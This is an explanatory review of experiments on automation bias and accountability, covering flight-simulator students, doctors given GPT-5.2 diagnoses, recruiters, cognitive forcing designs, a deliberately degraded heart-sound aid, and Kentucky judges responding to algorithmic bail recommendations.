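Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka's report describes an experiment that tested whether having a second person also reduces automation bias. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student was the pilot, who flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, and the other was the co-pilot. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring, but also gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

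The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. If two people each miss 31% of the events that an aid fails to announce, and they miss them independently, both would miss only about 10% of them, but the pairs missed far more than that.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did when working alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. In the simulator, it was hard to tell which student had failed, because only the pilot pressed buttons and a co-pilot who never looked at the gauges left no sign of it.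 If nobody can tell what each person did, neither is answerable, even if both have been told they are responsible.

The experiment doesn't prove that this was the cause. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and both students saw the same messages from the same aid. If both relied on it, they would tend to miss the same events, and the second person would add little even if both were trying hard. Professional crews also train together in ways that student pairs do not. A parallel NASA simulation found that two-pilot crews were also prone to automation bias, but no pilots flew alone in it, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

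Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared beside every recommendation from the aid, but this had no effect. The instructions beforehand also varied. Some students were told that they *could* check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and map, and others that they *must*. A third group also had to check, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them. The average number of commission errors was as follows.

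| Instructions before flying | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the last group, which had learned why people go wrong, did significantly better than the others, and even these students followed more than two wrong recommendations out of six. Ordering students to check was not enough, perhaps because no one was going to ask them whether they had done so.

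The training had no effect on omission errors, probably because knowing about the danger doesn't make it much easier to keep checking the gauges. A wrong recommendation gives a student something to question, but when the aid displays nothing, the student has to keep checking without any prompt for an hour, and the readings are mostly normal.

### What later experiments added

Researchers were slow to follow up this work. When Wilkins searched the literature for studies of accountability in people working with automation, he found only the student experiment from 2000 and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In the latter experiment, 52 students searched images in a simulated combat task, where a mistake could mean shooting at their own side or missing an enemy. They had help from an automated aid that was right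 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others.

Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they weren't accountable. This supports the earlier student result in a task unrelated to flying, and it suggests that accountability helps most when the aid is unreliable. But the sample is small for comparing two levels of reliability with and without accountability. It is also unclear what the accountable students did differently. They may have checked each recommendation, or given up on the aid and searched for themselves. Giving up may be sensible when the aid is wrong 40% of the time, but it would lose most of the benefit of an aid as reliable as Skitka's.

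This result may not hold for better machines for another reason. A person whose aid is wrong four times in ten soon notices, and an accountable person then has many chances to act on that knowledge. The aid in Skitka's experiment missed six events in more than an hour. As an aid improves, checks more often confirm what it displayed, and it becomes harder to keep checking.

Wilkins then tested whether accountability still works when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the rest believed that the researchers weren't collecting any data. The two groups differed in how much they shared, in their own scores and in their automated partner's scores. The title of a later journal article by León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*,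 indicates that people shared more when they were accountable.

The players who expected an interview did not report feeling more prepared to justify their decisions, and they didn't rate the work as more demanding. This is nearly the reverse of the result for the pilots, whose behaviour varied with how accountable they felt but not with the condition the researchers had assigned them. Part of the explanation may be that a question about feeling prepared doesn't measure felt accountability very well, since someone can feel thoroughly accountable and still feel badly prepared for the interview. The comparison group is also a problem, because its members thought nobody was recording anything. This implied that the game didn't matter, so they may have played carelessly.

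More recent work on automation bias considers the machine as well as its user. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that interface design can contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots. If so, an airline can fairly ask only so much of the pilot alone. A pilot held accountable for missing a gauge could reasonably reply that the designers put the computer's message in the middle of the screen and the gauge in a corner.

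None of these experiments shows how long the effect of accountability lasts, and Wilkins lists this among the main gaps in the research. The students flew for about an hour and knew throughout that they were in an experiment, whereas a pilot may work for years with the same system, which will be right on almost every flight.

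## Doctors, recruiters and officials told who is responsible

An organisation that introduces AI advice can tell its staff, at almost no cost and without changing the software, that they remain responsible for every decision. This is a weaker measure than the one in the flight simulator experiment, where students had to answer to an experimenter for their performance. A doctor can learn from a notice who will be at fault if a diagnosis is wrong, but she isn't accountable in Bovens's sense unless someone is going to question her about it. Several experiments bear on whether such a notice makes people examine AI advice more carefully even so.

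### Ninety-six doctors and GPT-5.2

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the most direct test. Ninety-six licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, worked through ten written cases online. The cases, half easy and half difficult, came from the question bank of China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctors gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a diagnosis, with reasons, from GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. Doctors could revise their own diagnosis only if it differed from the model's.

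The groups differed only in what they read about the responsibility of the doctor and the AI's developers. The "full responsibility" group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and the "equal responsibility" group read that the doctor and the developers shared responsibility. The "dynamic responsibility" group saw reminders about accountability when the doctor's diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group received no message about responsibility.

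| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Doctors who saw reminders at moments of disagreement got about 1.25 more cases right out of ten than the control group. Telling doctors they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. Those told they were equally responsible seemed to get about one fewer case right out of ten, but that could be chance (p = 0.07).

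The last column shows the gap between the doctors' accuracy and their confidence, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a lower number is better. The equal group did significantly worse than the control group. If the equal group was overconfident, which seems likely, its average confidence was about 0.88 although half of its diagnoses were wrong. If the other two groups were also overconfident, the dynamic group was about as confident as the control group (roughly 0.76 against 0.74), and its confidence matched its accuracy better mainly because it got more cases right. The better calibration therefore adds little evidence for the reminders beyond the improvement in accuracy.

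### More accurate, but perhaps not more careful

Final diagnoses can improve without more deliberation. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and GPT-5.2 correctly identifies a blood clot in the lung. Her score improves just as much if she copies the answer as if she rereads the case and finds her mistake. The published results do not separate the cases where GPT-5.2 was right from those where it was wrong, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the reminders reduced automation bias.

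The pattern of revisions partly supports the more flattering explanation. Doctors in both the equal and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI more often than the control group and revised more of their diagnoses. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, yet the equal group finished with the worst accuracy and the dynamic group with the best. If deferring to the AI were enough to explain the dynamic group's result, the equal group should have gained too. Perhaps the reminders helped doctors choose which diagnoses to change. But Liu and Wu compared the groups' final accuracy, not how much each improved. With only 24 doctors in a group, small differences in the accuracy of their first diagnoses could have carried through to the end.

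Doctors in both the equal and dynamic groups reported a lighter mental load and claimed less of the credit for themselves, yet the dynamic group performed best. This makes it harder to explain the equal group's result as Liu and Wu do. They suggest that sharing responsibility may have led those doctors to leave some of the thinking to the AI, much as people put in less effort when they work in a group.

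The design also gave doctors no chance to reconsider when they agreed with the AI, so the experiment shows only how they handle disagreement. A doctor whose wrong diagnosis matched GPT-5.2's went straight on to the next case. A matching answer feels like confirmation, so a careful doctor might want a second look at those cases.

The doctors read about their responsibility before they saw any case, which is when accountability worked best in Tetlock's experiments. Even so, the groups' first diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy. One reason may be that nobody in the procedure would ask the doctors to justify a diagnosis. Another may be that their mistakes came from gaps in knowledge, which extra effort does little to fill.

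The result for full responsibility is weaker evidence than it looks. Its confidence interval runs from about one case in ten fewer to one case in ten more, so the study could have missed a useful benefit. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. Physicians presumably expect to answer for their diagnoses with or without a reminder, so the statement may not have changed how responsible they felt. The earlier experiments with commercial pilots had the same problem. Liu and Wu take the result as a challenge to the legal doctrine that treats the doctor as captain of the ship, but a notice in an online study is far milder than a malpractice judgment.

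Hospitals might reasonably try reminders at the moment of disagreement, but they would first need to know what made them work. The full and equal groups also saw prompts, worded for their group, while working on each case, so the wording of the dynamic group's messages may have mattered as much as the timing. Users might also come to dismiss a reminder out of habit by the thousandth case, even if it helps over the first ten. Liu and Wu raise the possibility of such fatigue.

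### Recruiters warned that the software makes mistakes

Telling people they are responsible for a decision gives them a reason to care about it but no reason to doubt the advice they receive. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the two reasons separately. They asked 93 people, about 90% of them students, to play recruiters hiring a head of a marketing department and a manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five.

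The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister." The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' pages to find the errors.

All participants received general instructions for the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, so participants had to verify the ratings. These participants were also told that they were responsible for the choice. They expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, which made their situation closer to real accountability than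 that of the doctors with GPT-5.2.

| Average per participant | General instructions | Told they were responsible | Warned of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, marketing job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Interview transcripts opened, facility job | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, marketing job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, facility job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

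The warning significantly increased checking on the measures in the first two rows, compared with the general instructions. It made no significant difference on many of the others, such as the time participants spent on the applicants' pages in the marketing task. Telling participants they were responsible did not significantly increase checking on any measure, and neither message improved their choices.

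The lack of any improvement may be due more to the task than to checking being ineffective. Participants given only the general instructions already picked more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room to do better. Every group also opened the overview pages of about eight applicants in ten, which may have been enough to catch most of the errors. Across all participants, those who opened more pages chose better, but this may be because keener participants did both.

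The warned group chose no better than the group given general instructions, but it rated its own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7. Part of this difference comes from the questionnaire, which asked people whether they had considered all the information. An employer who relied on recruiters' own assessments would conclude that the warning had improved their decisions.

These results agree with those from the student flight simulator, where telling students to check did little by itself but training them on typical errors helped. A recruiter who believes the software is accurate may follow it and still feel fully responsible, because she thinks following good advice is the responsible thing to do. A warning would change how accurate she thinks the advice is and give her something to look for.

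The experiment is better evidence that warnings help than that responsibility has no effect. The responsible group opened more of the detailed pages than the group with general instructions, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be as large as the warning's effect. It is also unclear how much more responsible the group felt. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants whether they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under data protection law. The responsible group agreed more, but only its members had read about the law, and the question combined feeling responsible with having checked the ratings.

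"You are responsible" can mean that a person will take the blame, must monitor the system or has the right to challenge it. A junior recruiter, for example, may know that she will take the blame for a bad hire but doubt that she is allowed to reject the software's top candidate. Researchers registered a trial in 2026 that separates these three meanings.

### Making people decide before they see the answer

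Another approach, cognitive forcing, changes the order of work but not who is responsible. It interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision so that the person has to think about it. It comes from clinical medicine, where it can take the form of a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

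The researchers recruited 260 people online, showed them pictures of meals and analysed the answers of 199. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its advice at once. Others worked with one of three forcing designs, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to ask for it.

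When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice and explanation immediately found the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people without any AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the pictures, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs did no better than showing the advice immediately, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

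When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with designs they trusted and liked less. People who enjoy mental effort also gained more from forcing than people who don't. Staff could therefore resent the safeguard, and those who most need it could benefit least.

In the experiment with GPT-5.2, all four groups of doctors had to give a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Liu and Wu therefore tested messages about responsibility on people who had already gone through a form of cognitive forcing. The same messages might have more or less effect on doctors who see the AI's answer straight away.

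### An AI that slowly stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors who make their own decision first are better at noticing that a system has broken down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

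The participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They also saw a visual display of the sound and a one-word recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the display did not match the sound, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation first, and half had to classify the recording before seeing the recommendation.

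Participants' final answers were correct 81% of the time in the first ten recordings but only 58% of the time in the last ten. In the last ten, participants who chose an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The difference is little more than one recording in ten, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

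The participants who decided first stayed about as accurate in their initial judgments of the murmurs throughout the session, but their confidence in those judgments fell. Some also gave up correct first answers for the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, perhaps because of the advertised 96%. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in the system's reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed one.

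*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes contrary evidence from research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it, especially when a language model's explanation came first. The kind of advice may account for the difference. The heart-sound system gave only a word, and a participant could still listen to the recording with a fairly open mind. A fluent explanation can give a doctor a whole line of reasoning and the words to defend it later, so she can answer for the decision without having worked much of it out herself.

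Schlicker and colleagues did not vary responsibility, so their experiment can't show what a reminder or a later interview would have done. It does show how hard it would be to act on such a reminder. In the first ten recordings the participants did worse than the AI, and a conscientious doctor could have concluded from the 96% that she should overrule it less often, but following that policy ten recordings later would have been a mistake. More effort cannot do much for a doctor who is already listening carefully and has no good way to tell which of two answers is wrong.

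Real failures may be subtler than a fall to zero within 40 recordings, or may come and go. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may need to share the accountability, because they can follow a system's results over thousands of patients and notice a shift that no single doctor could see. This differs from the equal split that seemed to hurt the doctors with GPT-5.2, because the hospital would be responsible for tracking the error rate while the doctor remained responsible for her own patients.

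### Managers and the adviser they can defend

People who must answer for a decision also have to think about how their adviser will look to those they answer to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla start from research showing that people penalise an algorithm more than a human for its mistakes. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, they argue that accountability could make this worse, because a person who examines advice critically will notice the adviser's imperfections, such as the 10% error rate of an adviser who is right 90% of the time.

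Their experiment compared operating decisions, which concern how to run a business, with reporting decisions, which concern the figures the business gives to outsiders. It also varied whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, and whether participants knew that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. It tested whether a good record would count less in favor of an algorithm than of a human adviser, particularly in reporting decisions.

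A manager who estimates next month's sales to order stock will soon find out whether the estimate was any good. If she puts the same estimate into the company's accounts, an auditor may ask where it came from. She might then choose a colleague's figure over a more accurate one from an algorithm, only because she expects the auditor to distrust the algorithm. This would fit Tetlock's laboratory finding that people moved towards the views of an audience they thought they knew. Low reliance on an algorithm therefore doesn't prove that someone has checked it carefully. If the auditor regarded the algorithm as best practice, the same manager might accept its figures with as little thought.

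*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* examines whether people prefer human advisers partly because they can shift responsibility for the consequences onto them. If so, making managers more accountable could push them towards an adviser they can blame, even if that adviser is less accurate.

### Officials and advice that fits a stereotype

An official can follow an algorithm too readily or not readily enough, depending on whom the advice concerns. Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes about a group. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe finding this tendency in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants. Their experiments did not find that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a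 human expert who gave the same advice. On that evidence, the problem is less that machines have special authority than that people use advice from any source unevenly.

Suppose software flags two benefit claims as possible fraud, on equally thin evidence. An official accepts the flag against a claimant from a minority she associates with cheating, but investigates the other claim and clears it. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, because she followed the system in the first case and used her own judgement in the second, as her employer tells her to. The unfairness appears only when somebody compares how she treats similar claimants from different groups.

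This makes selective adherence hard to detect through ordinary forms of accountability. If an agency requires written reasons only for overrides, the official will have to explain why she cleared one claimant but not why she accepted the flag against the other. She can give good reasons for the override, so she will look conscientious in the agency's records. To find the bias, the agency would also need to ask about the advice she accepted and compare her decisions across groups.

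Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up experiment to test whether accountability reduces the bias. They repeated their earlier study, but before the decision they told some participants, chosen at random, that they would be accountable. The conference abstract describes the test but gives no result. Tetlock's findings suggest that the effect would depend largely on whether the official thinks her reviewer shares the stereotype.

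## Kentucky judges given bail recommendations

The doctors, recruiters and students in the experiments knew that their mistakes would harm nobody, whereas bail judges decide whether people awaiting trial go home or stay in jail. Judges in Kentucky could already learn an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk, and in June 2011 a new law added a recommendation from the algorithm about what to do. Albright used this change to measure the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a prediction.

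### Bail decisions by phone

A judge setting bail can release a defendant on a promise to return or require money first. Albright calls release without money "lenient bail" and calls requiring money or detaining the defendant "harsh bail." Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500.

Kentucky judges usually set bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge. The judge hears the charges and what the police say happened, and decides within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

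During the period Albright studied, the score predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, based on twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a past felony conviction added one. The total could range from 0 to 24, but officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

From June 8, 2011, the law recommended lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. Judges who wanted to require money could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

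The recommendation was much more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. It chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, not because the scores required it.

### Measuring the effect

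Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. She left those offences out because this would have changed the mix of defendants.

She first compared risk groups over time. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so their outcomes show what would probably have happened to the other groups without one. A general change in judges' attitudes, for example, should have affected all the groups. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

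But high-risk defendants differ from the others in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 gets the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.

The recommendation can't explain that whole gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cutoff and "high" for those just above it, and those just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so this is an increase of roughly 40%.

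Before the law, judges and officers could leave the risk level out of the call, but afterwards judges had to consider it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time rather than from the recommendation. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Gap in lenient bail between defendants on either side of the cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
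|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (label and recommendation differ) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If every judge who hears the label reacts to it in the same way, judges were already using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law. The effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" is then at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. Since the label was new in only a fifth of cases, it accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for these marginal cases. In a March 2024 version of Albright's paper, the estimate was 50%.

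The lower figure depends heavily on the estimate of 80%, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had been using risk levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow for the recommendation having no effect. Albright therefore also examined people accused of misdemeanours who had no points on the checklist. Anyone on the call could tell that these defendants were low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which is hard to explain if judges respond only to the predictions.

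Judges kept a good deal of independence, since they still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The effect on the jail population was also smaller than the change in bail decisions might suggest. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who were free before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal advocacy group. Part of the reason is probably that many defendants who have to pay bail can do so, so lenient bail saves them money but doesn't change whether they are released.

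### Albright's model of a judge

Albright's explanation rests on the assumption that judges want to protect their reputations. Harsh bail damages a judge's reputation if the defendant can't afford it and stays in jail, and lenient bail damages it if the defendant misses court or is rearrested. If a defendant commits a crime after the judge set harsh bail, the judge's reputation doesn't suffer, because the strict decision looks correct.

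The judge compares the expected cost of each choice, which is the probability of the bad result multiplied by its cost. Harsh bail is the cheaper choice when:

cost of detention / cost of misconduct after lenient bail < probability of misconduct / probability of detention

Suppose the judge's loss is 1 from detention and 10 from misconduct after lenient bail. The defendant has a 0.09 chance of misconduct and a 0.6 chance of being unable to pay. The ratio of losses is 1/10, or 0.10, which is below the ratio of probabilities, 0.09/0.6, or 0.15, so the judge sets harsh bail.

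Now suppose the legislature recommends lenient bail, and this halves the cost of misconduct to 5 because the judge can say she followed the recommendation. The ratio of costs becomes 0.20, which is above 0.15, so she sets lenient bail even though she has learned nothing new about the defendant. She now requires money from defendants like him only if their chance of misconduct is above 12%, up from 6% before the recommendation.

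Albright concludes that Kentucky's bail recommendation affected judges by changing how much blame they would bear for mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime after lenient bail, some of the blame goes to the legislature. Judges could already learn the risk level, so conveying a prediction would not explain the recommendation's effect.

### Whether less blame explains the change

The bail records show what judges decided but not how much blame they expected, so reduced liability is only one possible explanation. Albright uses "liability" broadly, to include damage to a judge's reputation as well as formal penalties. Her March 2024 abstract refers to "reputational cover," while the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions." The last phrase fits the evidence best because the data don't show what made lenient bail more attractive.

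Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City often said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. These cases suggest that officials have reason to consider how a decision will look next to a recommendation, but they don't show whether the public blames judges less for following an algorithm.

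A recommendation can also work as a default. A judge with a few minutes for each call may accept the recommended option without thinking about who would take the blame.

Another possibility is that judges were doing what the legislature wanted. *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011) states that courts "shall order" low-risk defendants released on their own recognizance or on an unsecured bond, neither of which requires money in advance. Courts also "shall release" moderate-risk defendants on the same terms, but must consider conditions such as GPS monitoring. *Pretrial Release and HB463* (Preston, 2011), a guide for public defenders, treated release as a legal duty and urged lawyers to appeal "early and often" against courts that didn't change their practices. A judge who switched to lenient bail may have wanted to obey the law or avoid a reversal by a higher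 court. If so, we may learn little from the Kentucky result about a hospital that buys software whose advice has no legal force.

Having to give a reason for an override could have had the same effect. In the example above, harsh bail has an expected cost of 0.6 and lenient bail an expected cost of 0.9. If the nuisance of explaining an override adds 0.4 to the cost of harsh bail, the judge switches to lenient bail even though she expects as much blame as before. Albright's data can't distinguish this from a reduction in blame, because both lead to more lenient decisions below the cutoff and no change above it.

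Lenient bail rose by about as many percentage points for defendants with no points on the checklist as for the rest. This is slight evidence against the theory that blame matters most, because these defendants were the least likely to cause trouble and judges had relatively little blame to escape. A default or a duty to explain would affect easy cases too. The evidence is not decisive, because the size of the rise also depends on how many judges were close to changing their minds.

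The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when officials' initial support for the tool waned (cited in Esthappan 2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*). The law gave judges the same protection from public criticism throughout, so attention from court administrators may have mattered more. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether judges must explain overrides and whether the public learns what the algorithm recommended.

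### Reasons for overriding but not for agreeing

Kentucky judges had to give a reason only when they overrode the recommendation. Many organisations have similar rules, because departing from advice seems to need more explanation than following it. The rule makes agreement slightly easier, which may be enough to affect a close case when the call lasts only a few minutes.

The requirement to give a reason is a weak form of accountability. "Flight risk" is a legal ground for refusing release, but it doesn't explain why this defendant is likely to flee. The judge gives the reason to a pretrial officer, an administrative employee who can hardly reject it and barely counts as a forum in Bovens's sense. The judge has also usually decided by then, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that explaining a decision already made leads people to defend it rather than reconsider it.

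The legislature required written reasons in a few situations. According to Preston's guide, courts had to give them when they refused to release people charged with certain drug offences or denied a defendant the credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail. So a judge might have to write an order in one case, say a few words in another and explain nothing in a third, even though a wrong decision could do the same harm in all three.

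There is a good argument for Kentucky's uneven rule, because it made judges explain only their harsh decisions. Wrongly jailing someone, like wrongly refusing a loan, is a mistake that nobody sees. Requiring a reason for harsh bail adds a little scrutiny to a choice that otherwise goes unquestioned. If the software recommended detention, the same rule would make judges explain only their decisions to release people, which already carry most of the risk of blame.

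Even in Kentucky, the rule does little to reveal unequal treatment. In slides on an earlier version of her study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The April 2025 paper omits this comparison, and the difference may not reflect bias, since defendants with the same risk can face different charges. If it does, a reason such as "flight risk" would still look acceptable in each file, and only a comparison across many cases would reveal the bias, as with the officials who check benefit claims.

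A court could also ask judges for their reasons in a random sample of cases where they accepted the recommendation. That would take some time, but judges could no longer count on avoiding an explanation by accepting it.

### How judges use risk scores in their explanations

Esthappan's interviews give some idea of what judges think about when they explain themselves. Esthappan spoke to 27 judges in four large urban courts across the United States in 2022 and 2023, and observed 50 hours of bail hearings in one of those courts.

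The judges worried a good deal about releasing the wrong person. In one court they spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, which meant not wanting today's decision to put them in the paper tomorrow. A risk score offered some protection. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify releasing a defendant when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions.

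When a score didn't support what judges wanted to do, they used the phrase "despite the" risk score and added a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan found that judges faced political risk if they released someone against the score and that person was rearrested, but not if they were harsher than the score suggested. This supports Albright's assumptions about blame. It also suggests why so many Kentucky judges could keep requiring money, the harsher choice.

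The interviews are weaker evidence that scores change decisions, because Esthappan relied on judges' own accounts and did not measure how scores affected release. Judge Hall, for example, may have decided to release the defendant before he mentioned the score to the victim. If so, the score changed only his explanation, which left out his real reasons. Albright's data show that decisions changed but do not record what judges were thinking.

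But judges can also have sincere reasons for ignoring a score. A judge called Garcia detained a man with a low score because he had been carrying a gun with a high-capacity magazine, which the score did not take into account. She also disregarded a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. A reviewer might disagree with either decision, but Garcia could point to something specific about each defendant.

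The same pressures affected two other judges differently. Judge Brown found scores most useful when he had run into court without time to read the file. Judge Thomas prepared especially carefully for hearings. Thomas did not mind the public disagreeing with a decision but did mind people thinking that the judge wasn't paying attention. That concern is close to process accountability, and it led to the careful preparation that supporters of process accountability would hope for.

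### When the algorithm recommends detention

Kentucky's recommendation countered judges' fear of releasing the wrong person, whereas a recommendation to detain would add to that fear. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who suffers an extra penalty for mistakes made by going against the algorithm's advice. The penalty might come from an audit or public backlash. It might also be psychological, because people tend to treat the recommended option as a reference point and feel losses from that point more strongly than gains.

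In their model, a judge who receives a recommendation to detain releases the defendant only if the chance of misconduct is no higher than:

cost of wrongly jailing / (cost of wrongly jailing + cost of wrongly releasing + penalty)

Suppose wrongly jailing someone does 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing someone does 4. Without a penalty, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less. A penalty of 5 units lowers the limit to 10%. Suppose the judge then considers the algorithm's advice, listens to the defendant and puts his risk at 15%. She will jail him even though she thinks releasing him would be better, so what she learned in the courtroom goes unused.

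McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this waste can be large enough to make any recommendation worse than none. They propose that the algorithm recommend detention less often, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge would lose some information in those cases but could use her own judgement without fear of the penalty.

Their penalty fits Kentucky less well, because overriding the recommendation there meant setting harsh bail. The risk was jailing someone who would have behaved well, and the public can hardly punish a judge for a mistake nobody sees. Albright's version, in which the recommendation protects judges who follow it, makes more sense in Kentucky.

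In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk-assessment tool so that the tool never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that officers then released people in about 5% of decisions, down from about 10%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

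An ICE officer therefore answers to someone who can reverse the decision, unlike a Kentucky judge, who gives a reason to a pretrial officer. The recommendation seems to have influenced supervisors as well as officers, which matters if the supervisor is meant to be an independent check. Officers may also have released fewer people because they expected to be overruled, and being overruled has drawbacks for them. Albright cautions that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so the ICE figures can't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

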